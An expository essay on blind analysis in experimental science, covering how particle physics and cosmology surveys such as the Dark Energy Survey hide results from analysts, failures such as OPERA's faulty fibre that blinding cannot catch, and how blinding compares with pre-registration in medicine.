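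Klein and Roodman advise researchers to design a blinding method "as simply and narrowly as possible". Physicists find mistakes by looking at data for things that don't fit, so each hidden plot removes a chance to notice one. For example, by its third published result on sin2β, BABAR had dropped the altered decay time. It plotted B⁰ and anti-B⁰ events together instead, because the asymmetry cancels in the sum, and found that the combined plot was enough to check the fit. KTeV had to remove its secret sign before the freeze, because the team could not fully evaluate its systematic errors without knowing which way the result moved. It kept the constant C, which was enough to hide the answer, until a week before the announcement.

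The same reasoning applies to data that physicists see while an experiment is running. Klein and Roodman would leave most of it visible, since displays of individual events or the state of the electronics usually reveal nothing about the result. MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, kept this basic information visible for all its data while hiding the signal region. Klein and Roodman make an exception for open-ended searches for strange events, because a physicist who has noticed such an event on a screen will find it hard to design cuts that reject it.

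Narrow blinding also lets colleagues examine an analysis before anyone knows the answer. At BABAR, analysts presented their work while the result was still hidden and revised it in response to feedback. A wider group or a review committee then decided when to unblind. Klein and Roodman report that in their examples blinding slowed the work only because analysts checked it more carefully before unblinding.

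They doubt that any of these methods can work where people accept or reject events one at a time by eye, because the person choosing can see the event. LIGO's searches for short bursts of unknown shape come close to this, since analysts check unusual events by hand for signs of a fault. Weinstein says the collaboration cannot claim those searches are truly blind.

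## Blinding a galaxy survey in stages

Cosmologists began to blind their analyses more than a decade after particle physicists did. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, trace the first case to 2006, when a team studying exploding stars added unknown offsets to its two main results, much as KTeV had done with ε′/ε. Muir and colleagues belong to the Dark Energy Survey, which photographed about an eighth of the sky from a telescope in Chile between 2013 and 2019. They argue that cosmologists can't simply copy the methods of particle physics. The signal in a galaxy survey is spread through all the data, so analysts can't hide just one region of it. Cosmologists also combine several kinds of measurement that depend on the same few properties of the universe. If they blinded the analysis by altering only one kind, the combined data might not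 fit any possible universe, and the analysts would notice.

Cosmologists also have only one sky to observe, whereas a particle physicist who doubts a result can record new collisions. The Dark Energy Survey's final analysis, published in January 2026, covers six years of images, and the team had already published a result from the first three. The analysts therefore knew roughly what their data would show before they started.

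### A number to aim at or avoid

The result that matters most here is S8, a measure of how clumped the matter in the universe is. It combines two quantities:

S8 = σ8 × √(Ωm / 0.3)

Ωm is matter's share of all the energy in the universe. σ8 is roughly how much the density varies, as a fraction of the average, between spheres about 40 million light-years in radius. Lensing surveys measure their combination better than either alone, because a universe with more matter looks much like one whose matter is more clumped.

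Cosmologists can also predict S8 from the cosmic microwave background, light that dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. They measure how uneven matter was then and use the standard model of cosmology to calculate how clumped it should be now. The Planck satellite's final data give 0.832 ± 0.013. Surveys of the later universe have mostly found lower values, such as the Dark Energy Survey's three-year result of 0.776 ± 0.017. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos (2026), in *Status of the S8 Tension*, date the disagreement to Planck's 2015 data and put most of the gaps since then between 1.6σ and 3σ. A real gap would mean that the standard model is missing something, perhaps about gravity or dark matter.

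An analyst could therefore have reasons to want different answers. A value near 0.83 would support the standard model, and one near 0.77 would agree with earlier lensing surveys and might point to a discovery. Muir and colleagues say that a team can accept an earlier result as true and build it into the analysis openly. But a team that wants to test its own result against the earlier one has to treat the earlier value as a possible prejudice. A good blinding method must then be able to move the data towards or away from that value without the analysts knowing whether it has done so.

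### What a lensing survey measures

In weak gravitational lensing, light from a distant galaxy bends slightly as it passes clumps of matter, which stretches the galaxy's image. The stretching is much smaller than the natural elongation of most galaxies, so nobody can measure it in one galaxy. But light from two galaxies close together on the sky passes many of the same clumps, so their images tend to stretch in similar directions. Astronomers average this slight alignment over millions of pairs to measure how clumped the matter is.

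Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, used the shapes of 140 million distant "source" galaxies and the positions of 9 million "lens" galaxies, most of them nearer. They measured three correlations: between the shapes of source galaxies, between the positions of lens galaxies, and between the positions of lens galaxies and the shapes of the sources behind them. Redshift, the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, indicates a galaxy's distance. The team sorted the lens galaxies into six groups by redshift and the source galaxies into four. The survey has only images in a few colours, so they estimated the redshifts from the colours.

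Small errors in any of these steps affect the answer. According to Pantos and Perivolaropoulos, overestimating the stretching by 1% raises S8 by about 1%. The three-year result differed from Planck's by about 7%, so an analyst could close part of the gap with a few small corrections in the same direction.

The analysis goes from images to a catalogue of galaxies, then to the correlations, and finally to quantities such as S8. Muir and colleagues think the images probably cannot be blinded without replacing them with simulated ones. Hiding only the final numbers is easy, but they consider it weak protection, because someone can forget to run the blinding code, or draw a theoretical curve over the measured correlations and read off the answer. The team therefore hid the result at three levels in the final analysis, and unblinded each one only after the data had passed tests set beforehand.

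### Altered shapes

At the first level, the team multiplied a function of each source galaxy's measured elongation by the same secret factor, between 0.9 and 1.1. They used a function of the elongation, rather than the elongation itself, to keep every altered shape physically possible. If the true S8 were 0.78, the altered shapes could make it appear to be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.86, a range that includes both Planck's value and the earlier lensing results.

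Before removing the secret factor, the team ran null tests, which check that quantities that should be zero are zero. For example, the air and the telescope blur every image, and the measured stretching should not be correlated with the blur. The factor doesn't affect these tests, because zero times any factor is still zero.

Rescaling the shapes does not change the positions of the lens galaxies, so a combined fit could show that the shapes and positions didn't match. Muir and colleagues could not find any change to the catalogue that kept all three correlations consistent, so they developed a method for the next stage.

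### Correlations from another universe

At the second level, the team changed the correlations to look as if they came from a universe with different properties. Muir and colleagues give the rule for each measured number:

shown value = measured value + [theory(reference + secret shift) − theory(reference)]

The reference is a known set of cosmological parameters, and the secret shift is a change to them. Software calculates each correlation under both the reference and the shifted parameters, then adds the difference to the measured correlation.

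In an invented example, theory makes the correlation between shapes equal to 4 × S8², and the correlation between lens positions and shapes equal to 10 × S8. The reference universe has an S8 of 0.80, and the secret shift is +0.04. The first correlation is 2.56 in the reference universe and 2.82 in the shifted one, so the software adds the difference, 0.26, to the measured value. If the team measured 2.43, the analysts see 2.69.

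| Correlation | Measured value | S8 from measured value | Shown value | S8 from shown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes with shapes | 2.43 | 0.78 | 2.69 | 0.82 |
| Positions with shapes | 7.80 | 0.78 | 8.20 | 0.82 |
| Positions with shapes, if the measurement had a fault | 8.30 | 0.83 | 8.70 | 0.87 |

Two measurements that agree before the change still agree after it, but at the wrong value of S8. If a fault puts them 0.05 apart, that gap also remains visible. If the analysts had altered only the first correlation, two good measurements would have appeared to disagree by 0.04.

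The rule is exact only when the correlations change in proportion to the parameters. That is only approximately true, so the rule works best when the reference is close to the truth. Muir and colleagues tested it on simulated data for the three-year analysis and found that it hid the answer without making the fit noticeably worse.

Abbott and colleagues ran a separate set of null tests on each correlation. They made all their choices about measurement and astrophysical modelling before looking at the true correlations, and they did not fit any cosmological model to the altered correlations.

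### Fits with the answer covered

At the third level, the team fitted the standard model to the true correlations, but the software hid the resulting values of S8 and the other cosmological parameters. The analysts could see only how good the fits were.

The team's main test gave each fit a score between 0 and 1. The score was the share of data sets expected from the fitted model that were less probable than the real data, so a score of 0.01 means that only 1% of those data sets were less probable. The team required scores above 0.01 for the fits and for most of seven checks comparing one part of the data with another. It exempted one of the seven in advance because simulations had shown that this check could give very low scores even when nothing was wrong.

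The analysts also compared the fitted corrections for distances, shapes and magnification with their independent estimates, since a large difference would suggest a fault. If every test passed, they would recalculate the expected random errors using the best-fitting cosmological model, still without seeing its parameters, and repeat the tests before revealing S8.

The team also agreed beforehand how to report the results. In a complicated model, the average value of a parameter can be shifted from the best fit even when the data are sound. If simulations showed a shift of more than 1σ for a parameter, the team would add a caveat to that parameter's result and leave the result out of the abstract and summary tables.

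### The second group of lens galaxies

Several tests failed at this last stage. The table gives four of the scores, for all the data and after the team removed the second group of lens galaxies.

| Test (score needed: above 0.01) | All data | Without the second lens group |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to all three correlations | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| The same fit, with dark energy allowed to differ from the standard model | 0.007 | 0.060 |
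| Shapes, predicted from the two correlations that use lens positions | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| Positions with shapes, predicted from the other two correlations | 0.000 | 0.053 |

One of the distance corrections for the second lens group had also moved close to the edge of its allowed range. The group holds about 1.3 million galaxies, or 15% of the lens sample. The collaboration's paper on the correlation between positions and shapes, *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), gives the group's redshift range as 0.40 to 0.55, the same as in the three-year analysis.

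The team looked for a cause without seeing S8. It tripled the range allowed for the group's distance corrections and for a magnification correction in another group. This raised the overall score only to the threshold of 0.01, and the fitted distances then disagreed with the original ones by more than 5σ. Using the older way of describing distance errors gave a score of 0.007. Leaving out one of the two sources of distance information made little difference. The team also checked its estimate of the random errors, since changing it by a few per cent can raise a score from 0.001 to 0.01, but the flaws it knew about were too small to explain the failure.

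Abbott and colleagues concluded that some unknown systematic error probably affects this group. They suspect the survey's colour filters, because the redshifts of these galaxies have long been hard to estimate from colour. They removed the group from the analysis, and the tests for their main model then passed. They reviewed most of the software and ran three rounds of blind fits before revealing the answer.

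They found S8 = 0.789 ± 0.012. When they put the group back after unblinding, S8 hardly changed, while Ωm and σ8 each moved by about 0.4σ. Including the group would have made the joint measurement of Ωm and σ8 at most 10% more precise.

The Dark Energy Survey team could not see S8 when it dropped data until the tests passed. The A2 meson experimenters could see the result they were protecting when they discarded the runs without a split, although the two cases can look alike. Abbott and colleagues also published the scores with and without the group. They say a detailed plan, written in advance, set out how to make decisions and prevented any from being made after the fact.

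The protection was weaker at this stage than at the earlier ones, though. The analysts could already see the true correlations and could have compared them with theoretical curves for different values of S8. Muir and colleagues warn about this kind of weak protection, and the analysts relied on it during the longest and most difficult part of the work. I see no sign that anyone made the comparison, and since S8 hardly depends on the group, they would have gained little by removing it.

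Tests of consistency also depend on the model that the analysts assume. Muir and colleagues point out that astronomers discovered dark energy through such a mismatch, when near and distant exploding stars did not fit a universe without it. A team that removes whatever disagrees with the standard model could therefore remove a discovery. Here the fit also failed when the team let dark energy vary in a simple way, and the problem was mostly in one group of galaxies, so a fault in the data is the likelier explanation. Even without that group, one test still failed, with a score of 0.004, in a second version of the analysis that used a more complicated model of how galaxies trace matter.

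### Where other surveys hide the answer

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures each galaxy's redshift precisely by splitting its light into a spectrum. Its main product is a three-dimensional map, which the team blinds by shifting the galaxies' positions in it. *Catalog-level blinding on the bispectrum for DESI-like galaxy surveys* (Novell-Masot, Gil-Marín and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps.

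In the first step, software converts each redshift into a distance using a secret model of the universe, then converts that distance back into a redshift using a known model. In the known model that Novell-Masot and colleagues use, a galaxy at redshift 0.800 is about 9.38 billion light-years away. If the secret model puts it 1% farther away, at 9.48 billion, the catalogue lists it at about 0.810.

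The second step disguises how fast clumps of matter are growing. Galaxies fall towards dense regions, and this motion changes their redshifts, so they appear nearer or farther away than they are. The software estimates this displacement and rescales it by a secret ratio. In one test, Novell-Masot and colleagues lowered the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.732, so a displacement of 5 million light-years became about 4.6 million. Using 25 simulated surveys, they found that the method still worked when they added a more complicated statistic based on triplets of galaxies.

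Novell-Masot and colleagues argue that the earlier in the analysis a team hides the result, the harder it is to reveal by accident. DESI's analysts can make maps, calculate correlations and fit models without seeing the true result. But the method leaves each galaxy's position on the sky unchanged, and older public catalogues list redshifts for some of the same galaxies, so an analyst could compare the two and work out the shift. DESI's method therefore relies on good faith, as KTeV's did.

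The Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), a European lensing survey, also works from altered catalogues. So did the main lensing analysis by the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, which uses the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. That team prepared several catalogues with the galaxy shapes scaled by different amounts, only one of them correct. The analysts didn't know which, so they had to do the analysis several times.

A later Hyper Suprime-Cam study needed a different blinding method. In *Hyper Suprime-Cam Y3 results*, Rana, More and colleagues (2026) checked the distances of sources by comparing how strongly the same lens galaxies stretch sources at different distances. Scaling the catalogues would not have hidden the result, because the study used ratios, and a common factor cancels in a ratio. If the true values are 0.012 and 0.008, the ratio is 1.5, and it stays 1.5 when both values are 7% too high.

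Rana and colleagues instead made four versions of the estimated source distances, shifting the two most distant groups, whose distances were the least certain. They encrypted the shifts with the public key of a team member who took no part in the analysis, so that only this person could read them. They ran the whole analysis on all four versions and unblinded once they agreed that the results were sound in each. Version 1 was the true one. When DESI released more data after the unblinding, the team put the comparison in an appendix and did not change the main result.

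The four versions were chosen to give cosmological results consistent with the survey's published ones, so that nobody could identify the true version by comparison. The method therefore hid the distance corrections much better than it hid S8, which the analysts could expect to be near the published value in every version.

The team for Euclid, a European space telescope, will need to protect both kinds of measurement, because the telescope records images for lensing and spectra for a three-dimensional map. *Euclid preparation XCV. Cosmology Likelihood for Observables in Euclid (CLOE)* (Joudaki, Pettorino and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that will compare Euclid's data with theory, and discusses blinding against confirmation bias. The software already predicts the correlations for any chosen universe, which the Dark Energy Survey's second level of blinding requires. Shifting the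 correlations would leave the catalogues unblinded, so the Euclid team would need another method to protect choices about galaxy shapes and redshifts from bias.

### The S8 disagreement after blinding

The Dark Energy Survey's S8 of 0.789 is still below the prediction from the microwave background. Abbott and colleagues combined Planck's data with data from two ground-based telescopes and got 0.836, which is 2.6σ higher. The difference fell to 1.8σ when they compared all the model's parameters instead of S8 alone, and to 1.0σ when Planck was the only source of microwave data. They report all three figures, and hiding S8 does not settle which comparison a team should emphasise.

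Pantos and Perivolaropoulos contrast this result with the latest KiDS result, 0.815 (+0.016, −0.021), which agrees with the microwave background within 1σ. They call the contrast a "striking bifurcation" and conclude that errors specific to each survey probably explain much of the disagreement, though they don't rule out new physics.

That contrast seems overstated. The Dark Energy Survey's result from shapes alone, the closest equivalent to the KiDS measurement, is 0.783 (+0.019, −0.015). It differs from the KiDS value by only about 1.1σ, and Abbott and colleagues describe the two surveys as consistent. Two surveys can agree with each other even if only one differs noticeably from a third value. KiDS's distance from the prediction also depends on which error is used. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos use a survey's lower error when its value is below the prediction, which puts KiDS 0.85σ away.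 The upper error seems more natural because the prediction lies above the KiDS value, and it gives 1.0σ.

The Dark Energy Survey's results have moved towards the value from the microwave background, from 0.747 after one year of data to 0.776 after three and 0.789 after six. In an open analysis, a drift like this towards an expected value would raise the suspicion of stopping bias. That explanation is less likely here because the team hid its results each time, though less thoroughly in the first analysis than in the last. The three results share much of the same sky, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

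## Opening the result, and the errors blinding does not catch

The Dark Energy Survey team looked at S8 only after its data had passed tests the team had set in advance. Every blind analysis needs a rule like this for when to reveal the result, because hiding a result protects only the choices analysts make before they see it.

### What to settle before looking

Klein and Roodman say that before a team opens a closed box, it should settle the cuts, the efficiency (the share of real signal events that survive the cuts) and the background expected inside. For a precise measurement, it should also settle the corrections and the estimates of systematic error. The search for errors has no natural end, so the team has to decide while it is still blind that it has searched enough. Otherwise, stopping bias can return.

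The blinding key is safest with someone who takes no part in the analysis, such as the outsider who kept the exact mass in the Irvine gravity experiment. KTeV's arrangement was less secure, because the experimenters themselves chose the starting number the program used to generate the offset.

Klein and Roodman suggest that a collaboration's internal review should require a wider group to approve the unblinding, as BABAR's did, so that the analysts don't decide alone.

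Accidental unblinding happens when an analyst learns the result before the freeze, or learns which way a pending choice would move it. A forgotten step in the software or a careless plot can cause it. If an offset leaks before anyone has used it, the team can draw a new one. But an analyst who has seen the true value will still know it under a new offset. In that case, the team can give her remaining choices to someone else, or describe in its paper what she saw and when.

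A team can also deliberately reveal part of the hidden information, as KTeV did when it removed its secret sign. This weakens the blinding from then on, and readers can judge by how much only if the team reports what it revealed.

### Background in the opened box

Suppose a team searching for a rare decay opens its box and finds events that are obviously background. The team forgot to include an ordinary cut that would have removed them. Klein and Roodman describe two options. The team can keep the events, treat them as background and publish the resulting weaker limit. Or it can apply the forgotten cut and work out how the whole procedure, including the late cut, affects the statistics.

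Keeping the events makes the limit weaker but still valid. In a hypothetical search where the team expected no background, three such events raise the 90% upper limit from 2.3 events to 6.7, so the lowest rate the experiment can exclude is about three times what it would have been with an empty box.

Applying the cut restores that power, but the analysts have chosen the cut after seeing the events it removes. Suppose a real signal would produce 2.3 events on average. The box will be empty in 10% of experiments and will hold one event in 23%. If the analysts can always find a reason to discard a single event, they will publish a limit of 2.3 in 33% of experiments instead of 10%, so their 90% limit is really a 67% limit. If they find a reason half the time, it is a 78% limit.

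A cut that rejects events recorded while part of the detector was switched off will seldom remove a real signal, and the team can test this on simulated signal events. A cut on some odd feature that the three events happen to share is much more suspect. Klein and Roodman advise teams to choose between the two options in advance, so that they can't pick whichever gives the more attractive result. A team that didn't choose in advance could publish both limits.

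The box may also hold more events than the team expected, with properties that don't fit the signal. Klein and Roodman allow the team to interpret these as background, as long as it doesn't adjust its cuts to reject or include individual events. They warn that it is hard to judge how likely each event is to be signal once the box is open. Some experiments avoid this problem by using a fit that weighs each event's probability of being signal or background.

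Neither option makes the blind result final. Klein and Roodman see no point in publishing a result the team knows is wrong, even if the team reached it blind. Freezing the analysis keeps the answer from influencing the team's choices, but a wrong sign in a formula is a mistake whatever the answer is. Klein and Roodman ask only that the publication describe the full procedure, including anything the team changed after unblinding.

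Corrections made after unblinding can still be biased, because blinding makes analysts check welcome and unwelcome answers equally hard only until they see the answer. After that, they are more likely to search for errors if the result is surprising. A late correction is therefore more convincing when the evidence for it doesn't depend on the answer, for example when someone has remeasured a cable. Publishing the blind value also helps. The Irvine group improved its analysis after unblinding and published the improvements along with the earlier measurement.

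### OPERA's early neutrinos

Klein and Roodman stress that blinding solves only the problem of experimenter's bias. A faulty instrument shifts the result by the same amount whether or not the analysis is blind.

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos that had travelled about 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) compared the neutrinos' travel time with the time light would take, about 2.44 milliseconds. Neutrinos have so little mass that the two times should have been practically equal.

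The team blinded the analysis by deliberately using the distances and timing delays it had assumed in 2006. These were badly out of date, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) early, far too much to be believable. The analysts kept these values until they had calibrated the whole timing system and measured the distance, and then applied the corrections.

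| Correction | Nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| Distance from the starting point at CERN to the detector | −798.7 |
| Delay in the signal that marks when the protons pass | −580.0 |
| Synchronisation of the clocks at the two sites | +350.7 |
| Other timing delays | +40.2 |
| Total | −987.8 |

This left the neutrinos 60.7 nanoseconds early, with a random error of 6.9 and a systematic error of 7.4. The result was six standard deviations from the speed of light. The blinding was weaker than KTeV's, because it hid the result only by using old calibrations, and a member who had the new ones could have calculated it. But there is no reason to think that anyone biased the result towards a speed that almost no physicist expected.

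The fault was in the timing system. An 8.3-kilometre optical fibre carried the time signal from a receiver on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. Adam and colleagues had measured its delay as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond, by two methods that agreed. During data-taking the real delay was about 73 nanoseconds longer, because the fibre was not properly connected to the clock. The underground clock therefore ran late, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

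The team tracked this down after it had announced the anomaly. It also found that the master clock's oscillator ran slightly fast. Cosmic-ray muons that crossed both OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 metres away, provided an independent check. The time between the two signals jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in about August 2008, stayed steady for more than three years, and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. Measuring the jump did not require knowing the speed of neutrinos, so this evidence did not depend on the answer the physicists expected.

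Other corrections partly offset the error in the fibre. In the revised paper, the neutrinos arrive 6.5 ± 7.4 (random) nanoseconds early, with a systematic error of about 8 nanoseconds. This result is consistent with the speed of light.

The original analysis included many checks, but a constant delay could pass all of them. The result was similar in 2009, 2010 and 2011, by day and by night, and at low and high neutrino energies. In October and November 2011, CERN sent shorter pulses of protons so that the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. This tested the statistical method, but the fibre was still badly connected, and exposing that fault required a separate check of the timing system.

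### MiniBooNE's low-energy excess

An experiment with a sound instrument can also predict its background wrongly. MiniBooNE sent a beam of muon neutrinos to a tank of oil 541 metres away and looked for electron neutrinos. An earlier experiment, LSND, had reported that muon antineutrinos were turning into electron antineutrinos over a short distance. If neutrinos did the same at the rate LSND suggested, MiniBooNE should have seen about 163 events on top of a background of 358. Most of that background came from electron neutrinos already in the beam.

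Aguilar-Arevalo, Bazarko and colleagues (2007) did a blind analysis in *A Search for Electron Neutrino Appearance at the Δm² ∼1 eV² Scale*. They developed their cuts only on samples that, according to simulations, could not contain many of the events they were looking for. After setting the cuts, they tested the hidden data in stages. A program fitted the data at energies between 300 and 3,000 MeV, compared the fit with the data in several variables, and reported only how well they matched, without revealing whether it had found a signal.

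Most of the comparisons were good, but for the energy visible in the detector the match had a probability of only 1%. The team reviewed its backgrounds, especially at low energies, where some are hard to model. It then released the size of the mismatch in each energy range without its sign, so the analysts still couldn't see whether there were too many events or too few. They found no specific mistake in the background, but before opening the box they raised the lower limit of the fit to 475 MeV. This removed much of the background with little loss of sensitivity to the signal that LSND had suggested.

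Between 475 and 1,250 MeV the team found 380 events, 22 more than predicted, a difference well within the errors. Below 475 MeV it found 96 more than predicted, with a random error of 17 and a systematic error of 20. The team's simple model of neutrinos changing from one type to another could not explain this excess.

The test of fit revealed a problem, and because the result was hidden, the team did not know how its response would change the answer. This protected the analysis only partly, because the team raised the limit using information from the signal region itself, and the new limit left out the energies where the data fitted worst. The good fit above 475 MeV, with a probability of 93% for no new effect, is therefore partly a result of that choice. Aguilar-Arevalo and colleagues reported the change and the excess in the same paper, so readers could judge both.

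Blinding could not show whether the low-energy excess in MiniBooNE's neutrino data came from a misjudged background or from new physics. *New MiniBooNE Results* (2009) lists proposed explanations, including sterile neutrinos, hypothetical particles that would interact even less than ordinary neutrinos. A second blind search, reported in *A Search for Electron Antineutrino Appearance at the Δm² ∼1 eV² Scale* (2009), used antineutrinos and found no significant excess at low energies. The same paper gives the significance of the earlier neutrino excess as 3.0σ.

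### Hadrons that looked like electrons

LHCb, an experiment at CERN, spent several years on a possible discovery that later disappeared. It measured the ratio of B meson decays into a kaon and two muons to decays into a kaon and two electrons. The Standard Model predicts a ratio very close to 1. *Test of lepton universality with B⁰→K*⁰ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (2017) reported ratios of 0.66 and 0.69 in two energy ranges for one kind of kaon. *Updated measurement of R_K at LHCb* (Lancierini, 2021) reported 0.846 for another kind, 3.1σ below the prediction. Physicists proposed new particles that would interact differently with electrons and muons.

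The new analysis, *Measurement of lepton universality parameters in B⁺→K⁺ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ and B⁰→K*⁰ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (2022), found all four ratios it measured compatible with the Standard Model. It gave much more attention to hadrons, such as pions and kaons, that the detector mistook for electrons. Each ratio divides muon decays by electron decays, so counting hadrons as electrons lowers it. For example, if there were 1,000 muon decays and 1,000 electron decays, and 100 hadron events were also counted as electron decays, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.91.

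In simulations, each kind of hadron decay had seemed to contribute a negligible number of false electrons, but there were so many kinds that their total was not negligible. The collaboration therefore estimated the total from data. It reversed its electron cuts to collect events that were mostly hadrons, then used other decays to calculate how many similar events would pass the normal cuts. It also tightened the cuts. For data from 2015 onwards, this reduced the share of kaons that passed as electrons from about 1.2% to less than 0.2%, but also removed about a tenth of the real electron signal.

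To check the estimate, the physicists repeated the fit without allowing for these hadrons and tightened the electron cuts step by step. The ratios shifted at first, then levelled off at values that agreed with the main result. This is good evidence that the hadrons were a real problem and that the collaboration did not just keep correcting until the ratios reached 1.

An older check had not exposed the problem. LHCb also compares muons with electrons in decays that pass through a particle called the J/ψ, where other experiments have shown that the ratio is 1. These decays are far more common, so a few false electrons hardly change the ratio, and the check can succeed even when the rare sample is contaminated.

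The LHCb case is an example of a missed background, not a test of blinding. If physicists count hadrons as electrons, the ratio will be wrong even if they hide it until the analysis is fixed.

### What the word "blind" is worth

One objection to blinding is that readers trust a result more than they should when it is labelled blind. OPERA's announcement reported a blind analysis and six-sigma significance, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign that the measurement was reliable. Neither covered the fibre fault, because the significance accounted only for errors the team knew about and the blinding guarded only against the influence of the team's expectations.

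The label "blind analysis" also covers very different amounts of protection. At Fermilab, two people outside the muon collaboration knew the clock's secret setting. OPERA relied on old calibrations, and MiniBooNE released some information in stages. To judge that protection, a reader has to know what the team hid, who could have found it out, and what changed after the unblinding.

This objection is a better reason to describe the blinding more fully than to give it up. Blinding makes it less likely that analysts steered a surprising result, which helps physicists decide where to look next. OPERA's analysts had little chance to steer the answer, so the natural place to look was the apparatus or the calibrations. Analysts may also relax because they feel protected, though Klein and Roodman saw the opposite in their examples, where people checked their work more carefully before unblinding.

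### Golub's case for character

Golub doubts that physicists have much of a bias problem, and he argues that blinding makes it harder to find systematic errors and to follow up unexpected events in the hidden region. He prefers the advice of his mentor, Zacharias, who often said that experimental physics was "really all about Character". Golub points to medicine, where even double-blind trials did not stop determined researchers from biasing their results, so journals had to require them to register trials in advance.

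He argues against Klein and Roodman using their own examples. He calls KTeV's blinding overzealous because the experiment had to remove its secret sign to study its systematic errors. He says that because the Irvine group had done its analysis blindly, it published the analysis even though it knew the analysis was wrong. He also takes Klein and Roodman's advice about events that don't look like the expected signal as proof that blinding does not remove preconceptions.

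The KTeV example is fair and is a reason to hide less. The Irvine example is weaker, because improving an analysis later does not mean that the first version was known to be wrong, and publishing both versions shows readers what changed. Golub is partly right about preconceptions, since a team must have some idea of what a signal looks like and may dismiss a discovery that looks different. But blinding is meant to control the wish to find a signal, which is different from having an idea of what one looks like.

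A larger problem with the argument from character is that character can stop researchers from doing what they know is wrong, but experimenter's bias works without their noticing. Golub himself quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's account of what happened after Millikan measured the electron's charge. When later physicists got a value well above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake, and when they got one closer to his, they "didn't look so hard". Feynman warned that the easiest person to fool is yourself. Honest physicists can fool themselves, and the ones in his account may well have been honest.

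The failures in medicine aren't evidence against blinding in physics either. Klein and Roodman say that blinding can't remove deliberate bias, and most of their methods would not stop an analyst who wanted to cheat. Blinding needs trustworthy analysts, who have to leave the key alone, admit to an accidental unblinding and report the cuts they added after opening the box.

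## Pre-registration compared with blind analysis

The medical journals that Golub mentions were asking for pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses and analysis in a public archive before they see the data. The archive records any change to the plan, so readers can compare the original with the published paper. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since adopted the practice.

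Nosek and colleagues (2017), in *Preregistration Revolution*, distinguish exploratory analysis, which generates hypotheses from observations researchers already have, from confirmatory analysis, which tests hypotheses on new observations. Both are useful, but a hypothesis drawn from a data set will naturally fit it, so the same data can't test it fairly. Researchers often mistake one kind of analysis for the other because of hindsight bias. Once they know a result, they feel they expected it all along, but a dated plan shows whether they did.

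A registered report adds a journal's promise to publish. Reviewers judge the question and the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it will publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan. They can make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a similar scheme that Martin Johnson had already started in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s.

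Pre-registration protects a result by making researchers choose their analysis before they see any data. Blind analysis lets them study the data first and hides only the answer. The difference matters most when the data contain something unexpected, because researchers using blind analysis can still adjust their methods before they see the answer.

### One slow participant

In an invented example, a team tests whether a training course helps people solve a puzzle faster. Six of the twelve participants take the course, and the team has registered a plan to compare the average times of the two groups. Eleven people finish within 30 seconds, but one takes 115 seconds.

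One extreme value can dominate an average, so many statisticians would now compare the groups' medians, or middle values. How this changes the result depends on which group the slow person was in. Both rows of the table use the same twelve times.

| Group of the slow person | Lead of the trained group, comparing averages | Lead of the trained group, comparing medians |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | −10.0 seconds (the trained group is slower) | 5.0 seconds |
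| Untrained | 18.3 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

Switching to medians is equally reasonable in both cases. But because of stopping bias, a team that hopes the course works is much more likely to see the need for it in the first case, where the averages make the course look harmful.

Pre-registration holds the team to its plan. The team can still report the medians, but only as an exploratory analysis, because it chose them after seeing the data. The confirmatory test remains the comparison of averages, which is a poor test for these data.

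Under blind analysis, a colleague shuffles the twelve times among the twelve people before giving the analyst the data. The analyst sees one time of 115 seconds and eleven of 30 or less, and decides to compare medians without knowing which row of the table applies. The colleague then restores the true order. The comparison is still confirmatory, because the result could not have influenced the choice of medians.

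A careful plan could have covered this case with a rule such as "compare medians if any time is more than three times the overall median", but nobody can write a rule for every surprise. Shuffling also has a limitation. If the course made people's times more variable, the analyst would not notice, because the shuffle would spread the extra variation over both groups.

Pre-registration also addresses some problems that blinding does not. A team could test ten hypotheses blind and publish only the one that worked. And unless the team deposits its frozen analysis somewhere, readers have to trust its claim that the analysis was blind.

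### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Researchers had registered all 25 trials published from 2000 onwards in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing the results, but had registered none of the 30 earlier trials in advance.

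Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge a treatment. Two of the 25 later trials (8%) did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 times.

Registration requires researchers to name the primary outcome in advance. Before 2000, they could measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever came out best, and seven of the 30 earlier papers specified no primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to pick their outcome afterwards, almost half of the later trials might have counted as successes, not far from the earlier 57%.

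Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The later trials might have compared new drugs with effective old ones, which is a harder test than a placebo, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry funding would be expected to make results more favourable. Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the gap, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

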